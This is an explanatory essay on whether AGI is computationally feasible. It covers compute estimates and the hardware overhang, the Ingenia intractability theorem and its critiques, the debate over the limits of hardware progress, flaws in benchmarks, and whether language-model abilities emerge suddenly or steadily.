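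Byrnes guessed that one gaming graphics card would be enough even to train an AGI from scratch, using less than a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. His example, GPT-4, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousandth of that would keep an RTX 4090 busy for more than seven years at its full rated speed, so training on one card would require an even larger reduction. He allowed that one card might take many months and expected researchers to use about ten data-centre chips, which he thought would finish in a couple of weeks. This assumes that the program can learn at least a hundred times faster than a child. A program that learned no faster than people do would need twenty years to learn what a twenty-year-old knows.

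### Hardware overhang

If the right program needs little computing power and people discover it late, they will already own many machines that can run it. AI researchers call this surplus a hardware overhang, or compute overhang. AGI would then arrive abruptly, even without a sudden jump in ability, because nobody would have to wait for factories to build more chips. LineShine alone can do enough arithmetic for about 22,000 AGIs at human speed if each needs Byrnes's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s, or 22 if each needs the commenter's 10^17.

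Some people have cited the overhang as a reason to build AGI soon. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff, because the overhang would be smaller. Byrnes thought it was too late for that argument, since the world already had enough chips to run a huge number of AGIs. By 2025, he expected there to be enough for hundreds of millions.

The overhang would exist even if his very low estimates were wrong. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander considers what would happen if language models fell short and researchers invented something better in 2030. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and the release of ChatGPT. He thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. They have now built the data centres, so any leading company willing to bet on a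 new method could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

Greenblatt argued that before anyone has an AGI that trains on a gaming card, somebody will have a cruder version that needs perhaps a thousand times more computation than a brain, and will run it on a much larger cluster. He expected such systems to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card was enough. In that case, people would use up some of the overhang on inefficient early versions. Byrnes replied that a partial version of a brain-like program might do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would scale it up until it was nearly finished.

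### Why has nobody found it?

McCarthy's version of this view fits awkwardly with the history of the field. In 2007, after researchers had looked for the mechanisms of thought for half a century, he described the two main lines of research, studying people and studying the problems the world presents, as a race in which "both racers seem to be walking". He also wrote that programs did not yet understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Large training runs later made such learning possible without the understanding he thought necessary.

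This objection applies less to Byrnes, because he also expects most of the program's ability to come from a learning algorithm. He still has to explain why companies with billions of dollars at stake haven't found an algorithm that needs far less computing power. He conceded that profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for long, but gave a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite the promise of a million-dollar prize and lasting fame, but the proof might still turn out to be short.

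These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, but not that there is one to find. Byrnes points to the brain as evidence that there is. Alexander suggests that a better method might also go unused because big companies have little reason to gamble on one while language models keep improving with more computation. New methods have tended to take over when an old one stopped improving that way.

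### The cost of finding a program and the cost of running it

Even if McCarthy and Byrnes are right that the program would run on modest hardware, finding it could take enormous effort. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually get AGI onto a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand.

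The history of language models gives some idea of how the two costs relate. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes tentatively splits the saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the machine, and 8 from better training data. The $73 covers the training run but not the seven years of other people's research that preceded it.

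Small models often depend on large ones more directly. In a method called distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a bigger and better one, which has to be trained first. By one estimate, the computation needed to run a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year, and Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason.

Some improvements are also hard to notice without big experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a new algorithm that is twice as efficient as the old one in a training run of 10^15 FLOP and a thousand times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who could do only the small run would see a minor gain and might drop the algorithm. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar case, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Its final training run took 2.8 million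 chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1, and the innovations that helped it most work best at large scale.

Byrnes replies that the program he expects would need so little computation that researchers could test ideas quickly, and that it wouldn't depend on carefully prepared data. He also thinks the record for language models is less impressive than people say. Apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against training data, he credits better learning algorithms with perhaps a tenfold gain in training efficiency since 2018. To him, this suggests that researchers get close to the best efficiency soon after they find a method that works. He calls the analogy with language models weak evidence and says he has no experience training them.

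His reply covers what it takes to improve the program after somebody has found the main idea, and says much less about what it takes to find that idea. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what a human brain does in a lifetime and about what GPT-3's training took, cost $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. Many university groups could then afford experiments of that size. If a program that runs on modest hardware exists and experiments on the scale of one lifetime are enough to find it, the next decade is a good time to look, though the commenter put the chance of AGI in that decade at only about 20% if progress on current methods fizzled out. Another reader asked why one lifetime should be the right measure. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, using vastly more data than any child gets.

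## The view that intelligence needs more computation than practical runs supply

Computer scientists can already describe programs that would hold an intelligent conversation, or make nearly optimal decisions, if run on a large enough computer. To conclude that AGI is infeasible, someone would also have to show that no program can achieve it with much less computation, or that finding such a program would take too much computation.

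### Programs that are intelligent on paper

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine for passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person. Before the test, a huge team writes out every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and stores them in the machine. Each time the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next reply from it. The judge gets an hour of intelligent answers, but Block thought the machine was about as intelligent as a toaster. He wanted to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

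Philosophers now call this a giant lookup table. We can roughly estimate its size from Gwern's figure that people predict text with an average error of about 0.7 bits per character, which implies about 2^(0.7*n*) plausible texts of *n* characters. A conversation of only 1,000 characters, a few minutes of typing, could go in about 5 × 10^210 ways. The observable universe has far fewer atoms than that, so there isn't enough memory to store the table, or enough people to write its entries. Running time would not be a problem, because the machine follows one branch of the table at a time and would finish the conversation in a few thousand quick steps.

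The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the same table in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) to narrow down what a sceptic can claim. For a conversation of any fixed length, the table exists as a mathematical object, so some program passes the test. A sceptic must therefore argue either that no program of manageable size and speed can pass, or, like Block, that what goes on inside the program matters. Aaronson suggested looking at how the resources grow as the conversation gets longer. The table doubles in size roughly every one and a half characters, while people use the same brain for long conversations as for short ones.

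A more ambitious paper design is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI is an agent that acts in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. To choose an action, it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, and discards those that conflict with what it has observed so far.
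2. It gives each remaining program of length *ℓ* bits the weight 2^−*ℓ*, so a 10-bit explanation counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one.
3. It works out which action leads to the highest total reward, averaged over all these programs with their weights.

No computer can run AIXI, even with unlimited time. Some of the programs it considers never produce their next output, and Turing showed that no algorithm can always identify them.

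Hutter therefore also defined a limited version, AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs up to *l* bits long and gives each at most *t* units of time per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will lead to. Before it starts, AIXI*tl* searches for a proof that each program never overestimates its reward, and it discards those for which it finds none. It then runs the rest at every step and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any single program it keeps.

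This version is computable, but each step takes time proportional to *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 1,000 bits, there are about 10^301 candidate programs. That limit is only 125 bytes, shorter than a text message, so it would exclude almost any useful program. Even if every candidate needed only a single operation, LineShine would take about 10^275 years to make one decision, and each bit added to the limit would double that time.

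AIXI*tl* fails for lack of running time only because it tries every program up to a set length. AlphaZero shows how much computation a better method can save. Even if 50 million parameters are enough for it to play chess well, nobody could have found their values by trying every combination. Training found good values because it changes the parameters a little at a time in directions that reduce the error. A case against AGI needs a lower limit on the computation that intelligence requires, but AIXI*tl* gives only an upper limit, and the real requirement could be hundreds of orders of magnitude lower.

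### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved a lower limit for machine learning. They consider the idea that human cognition is a form of computation useful for explaining the mind, but they object that AI researchers have taken this theoretical possibility to mean that people can build such a system in practice. They call building one "intrinsically computationally intractable".

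They named their theorem after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to create a human-like AI from data about human behaviour. She works under idealised conditions, so that if she can't do it, real engineers presumably can't either. Her data consist of pairs, each made up of a situation *s* and what a person did in it, *b*. She can draw such pairs from a probability distribution *D*. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, with a description no longer than some limit *K*, for which

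probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B_s* ≥ |*B_s*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B_s* is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. The fraction is the score a program would get by choosing at random. If there are ten possible replies to a message and a person might give either of two, random choice succeeds 20% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do slightly better.

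The margin *ε*(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it stays above 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. With *d* = 2 and *n* = 1,000, an advantage of one in a million would be enough. Her learning method may also fail most of the time, since its chance of success only has to stay above a limit of the same kind. This very low standard for being human-like makes the theorem stronger, because if no feasible method can reach it, none can reach a higher one.

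The proof connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies strings of *n* bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a small, fast program exists that gets every label right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which is true. The proof relies on a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that this problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give a fast method for the party host's problem and every other problem in its family.

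Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 50%.
2. Run the learning method on the labelled strings to get a program.
3. Test that program on new strings from the same source.
4. If it clearly beats 50%, a good program exists. If it doesn't, even after repeated attempts, there is no good program to find.

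A score of 51% on 40,000 new strings, for example, is very unlikely to be luck. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists, and if they are right, AI-by-Learning is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys". The IT news site Computable reported their result as meaning that there will never be enough computing power to reach human-level AGI by machine learning. Unlike the lookup table argument, theirs is about how long training takes. As the situations become more complicated, training would take longer than anyone could wait.

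### Does the theorem apply to people?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) traces a serious gap in the proof to a change in the meaning of the symbol *D*. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A learning method might therefore work on human behaviour but fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then nobody could use it for the second step of the procedure above.

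The remaining argument is a proof that no fast learning method can learn some kinds of data, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. One example is labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can practically work backwards from the output. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is this hard to learn, and a good deal suggests that it isn't. For instance, a model of how people play chess can rule out every move that breaks the rules.

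Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. The proof would even apply to learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is trivially easy.

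The party host's problem is another example. It is NP-complete if the conditions can each mention three guests, but if every condition mentions at most two, a fast method can solve it even for four hundred guests. So a host can't conclude that their own party is hard to plan just because the general problem is hard. To show that AGI is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

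Their one restriction on *D* is that a computer can sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has presented this restriction as significant, but argues that it excludes far too little. It still allows distributions full of ungrammatical strings that people would hardly ever produce.

A better repair might start with people's ability to carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble information. No learning method can predict the result when somebody encrypts a message with a secret random key that they use only once, but nobody expects an AGI to guess the key. For longer calculations, people need pen and paper because their working memory is limited, and learning may become easier if the data include the written steps. Guerzhoy also thinks that if people execute only known algorithms or close variants, the training data could include code for them. The repair would still need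 an example of human behaviour that is worth learning but that no method can learn.

Writing is a kind of human behaviour, and trained language models beat chance at predicting it by far more than Dr. Ingenia needs. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes how the required computation grows as *n* increases without limit. But it means the theorem can't be used to predict that a training run of a particular size will fail.

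Every learning method also favours some patterns over others, which researchers call its inductive bias. Convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, are built to detect the same features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs well. Without assumptions about the data, no method is better than any other on average. A report by the Dutch linguistics site Neerlandistiek (2024) on a talk by van Rooij describes the task as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Developers always make such assumptions, and children's brains also favour some patterns from birth.

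The argument could still hold if finding the right biases itself takes an extremely large amount of computation, which is why some researchers try to estimate how much re-running evolution would take. The theorem gives no estimate of that amount, and Guerzhoy's reply doesn't show that it is small. He says he hasn't proved the opposite of the original claim, and that a good bias for training AGI might never be found.

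*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and denies that complexity theory has practical implications for the limits of AI or human abilities, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions to problems whose size keeps growing. That is too sweeping, since banks rely on encryption that nobody can break with existing machines, which shows that some problems are hard at the sizes people use. The trouble with the Ingenia theorem is that it doesn't connect this kind of hardness to human behaviour.

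Van Rooij and Guest also object to current AI research on grounds that don't depend on the theorem. In a Radboud University news item, they compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood what caused them. In their view, a model that imitates people doesn't explain cognition any more than a table explains the tides. They may well be right, but an engineer who wants a machine to do intellectual work could be satisfied with a very good imitation that explains nothing. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest also worry that AI hype could damage psychology, a field whose theoretical foundations they consider weak.

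### Dettmers on the end of hardware progress

An engineer can argue that AGI is impractical without proving anything about all possible programs. Tim Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is best known for methods that let people run and train large models on modest hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that computing hardware is close to its physical limits and that AI progress will slow as a result.

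Dettmers starts with the difficulty of moving data. A processor can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it. Memory close to the processor is fast but small, and larger memories are slower because they are further away. As transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves much faster than that of data movement. He says that manufacturers could easily make a chip capable of 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times an exascale machine, but no memory could supply it with numbers quickly enough to make it useful. LineShine scores poorly on the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark for the same reason.

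He then argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. In the formula Gwern used for GPT-3, for example, each tenfold increase in computation reduces the error by only about a tenth. Suppose a developer's first run costs $100 million and each later run uses ten times as much computation as the one before. If the price of computation falls tenfold before each new run, every run costs $100 million. If the price stops falling, the next three runs cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion.

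According to Dettmers, falling hardware costs used to offset the growing demand for computation, but they no longer do. He thinks graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that can each raise performance only once, such as circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Shortening the numbers further would gain little. He expected improvements in how companies connect chips into racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025, he said scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

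Those one-off features have been worth a lot, though. Byrnes credited cheaper hardware with cutting the cost of matching GPT-2 sixfold between 2019 and 2026. That saving came after Dettmers thinks performance per dollar had peaked, but he can reply that it came from features nobody can add twice. So the disagreement is over whether engineers will find more such features, and a list of the ones they have already used can't settle that.

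### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers a week later in the essay *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu also leads the team at the cloud company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and inference often uses less than 10%. Existing models were also trained on older hardware, so their abilities don't yet reflect the newest chips or clusters of more than 100,000 of them. The company expects another tenfold improvement from designing software and hardware to fit each other. Together AI sells computing services, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but other engineers can easily check the utilisation figures.

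Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would make a training run five times faster, though no real system reaches 100%. Changing from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could roughly double the speed again, so the tenfold improvement is the best case. By the GPT-3 formula, that reduces the error by about a tenth. Fu has therefore found one more improvement of the kind Dettmers describes, but probably not a lasting way to avoid exponential growth in the resources needed. Much of the unused capacity also exists because chips are waiting for data, which was Dettmers's original point. Dettmers and Fu appeared together in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again emphasised the movement of data and Fu the performance that engineers haven't yet exploited.

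Dettmers's forecast covers only a few years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* ignores human constraints and estimates what physics would allow. Chips could still improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Better software might add the equivalent of another factor of 10^12. These estimates are compatible with a slowdown in 2027, because they leave out the time and money the improvements would require. But they count against Dettmers's stronger claim that the field is near a physical boundary.

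*Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to an older essay by Dettmers, points out that chips can keep getting cheaper even after their performance reaches a limit. Manufacturers can cut costs through experience and larger-scale production, even if the design stays the same. Someone who can't buy a faster chip may still be able to buy ten for what one used to cost.

Another objection in the same reply is that Dettmers leaves out computational shortcuts. He discusses software in his later essay, but he thinks that the transformer is already close to the best physically possible design and that new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. This is his main disagreement with Byrnes, who expects a very different kind of program to need far less computation. If Byrnes is right, AGI would be affordable even if chips stopped improving today.

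Dettmers's own research illustrates how easily a software problem can look like a shortage of computation. In a 2026 post, he describes a model of 8 billion parameters that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software. The model often got function names slightly wrong. When Dettmers added a search that matched its attempts to existing functions, it solved 7%. Ensuring that its commands ended properly raised this to 14%, and similar changes raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored in similar set-ups at the time. Such fixes can only bring out abilities a model already has, so they don't show that software can replace training in general. But anyone who judged by the first score would have greatly overestimated how much bigger the model needed to be.

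Part of the dispute is over how to define AGI. Dettmers thinks it should include physical work, and he expects robots to have limited impact because data from the physical world are expensive to collect. That objection doesn't apply to a machine that only has to do intellectual work. He still takes current systems seriously, and on the podcast he told listeners to use AI agents or be left behind.

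His argument is mainly about money and only indirectly about running time. If the speed that a given budget can buy stops rising, a larger training run needs either a bigger budget or more time on the same machines, within the limits on how long anyone can keep a job running.

### Landgrebe and Smith on mathematical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) fall outside all three of the main positions because they think no amount of time or money would produce AGI. *Why machines will still not rule the world* defends the thesis of their earlier book that AGI is mathematically impossible, which they state is "not a claim about computational speed or hardware". A computer runs algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and in their view nobody can obtain an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence. Running an inadequate model for longer would still give inadequate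 results.

Their formal argument uses ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so average wealth across many gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a typical gambler wins about as often as they lose, and a win followed by a loss multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so they lose about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the typical gambler has about 52 cents after 100 rounds, while average wealth is about $13,000 because a few gamblers are extremely lucky.

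Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning, whose usual guarantee is that a model that makes few errors in training will make few errors later if the later data come from the same distribution. They argue that the later data never come from the same distribution, because people and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems that keep changing. Low error in training then doesn't guarantee that the model will perform well in the world.

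But losing a guarantee doesn't make failure certain. The gambling example is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it is too simple to stand for real complex systems. Non-ergodicity alone is therefore not enough to support their conclusion. They also need the claim that complex systems have no regularities a program could use to respond adequately to something new.

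Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that human brains respond adequately to new situations, and as materialists they don't attribute this to anything beyond physics. But they argue that nobody could measure and write down what a brain does. An exact simulation would have to start from the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the environment that exchanges energy with them. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path that the brain might take, and wouldn't predict an open environment.

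This seems to ask too much of a machine. A person starting a new job can't predict the company's future and follows only one path through it, but can still do the job. If a simulation did the same, it would be intelligent by any ordinary standard. Builders may not need a model of the brain either, just as Hillis didn't need to understand the sorting programs he evolved. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that a sorting program has a fixed task, whereas general intelligence must handle tasks that keep changing. They also admit that their position allows for simulating a brain in principle, and deny only that anyone could obtain the model in practice. This claim is weaker and more empirical than "mathematically impossible" suggests.

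They also argue, with good reason, against treating benchmark scores as evidence of general intelligence. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the SWE-bench coding test on which leading models scored near 80%. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests the solutions were in their training data.

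Memorised solutions raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct answers, which many of the flawed problems had, lower it. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems it examined, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark, so a perfectly competent programmer might have scored well below 100%. The audit is a good reason to distrust the figure of 80%, but it doesn't show what the right figure would be.

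Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with private software, when it appeared in 2025, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the new tasks were longer and more difficult as well as less exposed. They cite similar doubts about tests of expert knowledge, where some models could guess the wording of wrong answers that researchers had hidden. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result.

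Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this proves AGI impossible, since a faulty test can't show that an ability is missing. They predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen material will prove it, because, they say, models can't cope with sequences of text that were absent from their training data. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the fact that models routinely answer newly written messages of 1,000 characters. There are so many plausible texts of that length that a new one is almost certain to be absent from the training data. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that models still solve some problems on tests designed to prevent memorisation.

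## Whether ability rises suddenly or steadily as computation grows

If ability rises steadily with computation, a developer can test some small models and estimate how big a model would have to be to do a given job. If ability rises in jumps, tests on small models can't show when the next jump will come. The next training run could then produce AGI, or AGI could need far more computation than anyone can carry out, and nobody could tell which from existing models.

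### The claim of sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation. Then the version with 13 billion parameters, which took 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, began to get answers right. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much computation to do the same. For three-digit addition alone, Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

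Experts had already misjudged one such case. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the cause was GPT-3 reading text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a one-way design and about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

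Wei and colleagues expected that smaller models would gain the same abilities with better training data, and they didn't claim that an ability needs a fixed amount of computation.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the marker gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10:

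| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The first two columns change gradually. The last one stays near zero and then shoots up, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model.

Schaeffer and colleagues combine this with the steady fall in prediction error as models grow. If the error per token is (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and *α* is negative, then the chance of getting one token right is exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*). They raise that to the power *L* to get the chance that every token in an answer of *L* tokens is right. This assumes that tokens are independent, which real tokens aren't, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

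The addition figures fit this explanation quite well. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, whole-answer accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Digit accuracy then rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling of model size over the first step and 13 over the second, so it slows slightly where the whole-answer score seems to rise suddenly. Wei and colleagues' own table also shows GPT-3 managing three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters but four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion, as one would expect if longer answers offer more chances for error.

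Small tests can make steady improvement look sudden. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions, so it will look as if it can't do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on many more sums than earlier researchers had, and every model, even the smallest, did better than chance. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of wrong sums, accuracy improved smoothly with model size.

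"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the claimed jumps in ability. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match with the right answer and one that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option as most likely. The paper also shows that a strict enough scoring rule can produce "emergent" abilities in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any.

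In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer said that bigger models do perform better, but that he saw no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. Other scientists interviewed by Quanta Magazine thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of Schaeffer's objection. They measured the error on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell even in small models whose scores hadn't changed. But they pointed out that this doesn't show at what size the score will start to rise, and that jumps also occur in classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong.

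A jump in whole answers also matters to the people who use them. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with one wrong digit. The effect is much stronger for longer jobs. If a job takes 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it, a worker who gets 99% of steps right will finish about one job in 23,000. At 99.9% it's more than one in three, and at 99.99% it's nine in ten. So a machine could go from useless to dependable at long intellectual work while its accuracy at each step rose gradually by about one percentage point. Only someone who measured accuracy at each step would see this coming. Workers who notice and correct their mistakes would do better than this at each of these accuracy levels.

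### Thresholds in the prediction error

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than thirty models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and with the same design, varying only the number of parameters and the amount of text. They compared the models by loss, the average prediction error on the training text, rather than by size. A loss of 2.2 on their scale means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%.

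Three of the models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Du and colleagues saved a copy of each at regular intervals during training and gave every copy the same twelve tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose smoothly from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Those four were a set of exam questions and a set of mathematical word problems in English, and one of each in Chinese.

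Du and colleagues marked the exam questions again with smooth scores to test whether the scoring rule had caused the threshold. The threshold remained when they used the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The loss study showed that a model can improve this score by becoming less confident, without getting any better at picking the right answer, which weakens the earlier argument. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the Brier score also improved before the threshold, but it stayed at 0.75 or worse until the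 loss reached 2.2.

They therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. In symbols, the score above chance is 0 while the loss *L* is at or above a threshold *η*, and *f*(*L*) once it is below. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss depends on the number of parameters *N* roughly as

*L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*

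where *L*∞ is the error that no amount of size removes, and *N*₀ and *α* are constants. The ability then first appears at *N* = *N*₀ × (*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*), which is the kind of critical size that Wei and colleagues had reported.

This is good evidence that some thresholds aren't just a product of how answers are marked. But the score rises gradually once the loss reaches 2.2, and the loss itself falls slowly as computation grows. If the formula Gwern used for GPT-3 applied here, going from a loss of 2.4 to one of 2.2 would take about six times as much computation. Du and colleagues also tried the smooth scores only on the exam questions, so all-or-nothing marking may still explain some of the flat stretch on the word problems. They warn that loss figures from different training texts aren't comparable, and that further thresholds at larger scales aren't guaranteed.

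Nobody has fully explained why the corner exists. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are just harder. Wei and colleagues had suggested that a network may need at least as many layers as a problem has sequential steps to solve it in one pass. Such problems would then require a minimum network size, though a model can partly get round this by writing down its intermediate steps.

### Does emergence need a jump at all?

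Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the abilities are emergent because they belong to the whole network and cannot be derived from the behaviour of single neurons. He thinks the arguments about scores and loss thresholds miss this point. He stresses how sensitive the networks are to small changes. In one experiment he cites, changing a single connection strength by about 10^−10 before training altered the result as much as choosing entirely new random starting values.

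That sensitivity doesn't make abilities unpredictable, though. Du and colleagues' models had different starting numbers and different sizes, yet their scores fell on the same curves. Training runs seem to be like the weather, where a forecaster can't predict a given day next year but can be fairly confident that July will be warmer than January.

Krakauer and colleagues look for a new and simpler description of the system, so for them even a steep rise in test scores isn't enough to count as emergence. They discuss double descent, in which a neural network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets bigger, but reject it as evidence of emergence because ordinary curve fitting does the same thing. They are more impressed by unpublished work on an image network, which found that the statistical pattern of its connections changes in kind where the error peaks.

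Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't notice that two of them are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. A good mathematician may be poor at arithmetic and still explain a great deal with a few ideas, often by seeing that one thing resembles another. They call this doing "more with less", and they think language models have so far shown only a growing collection of capabilities.

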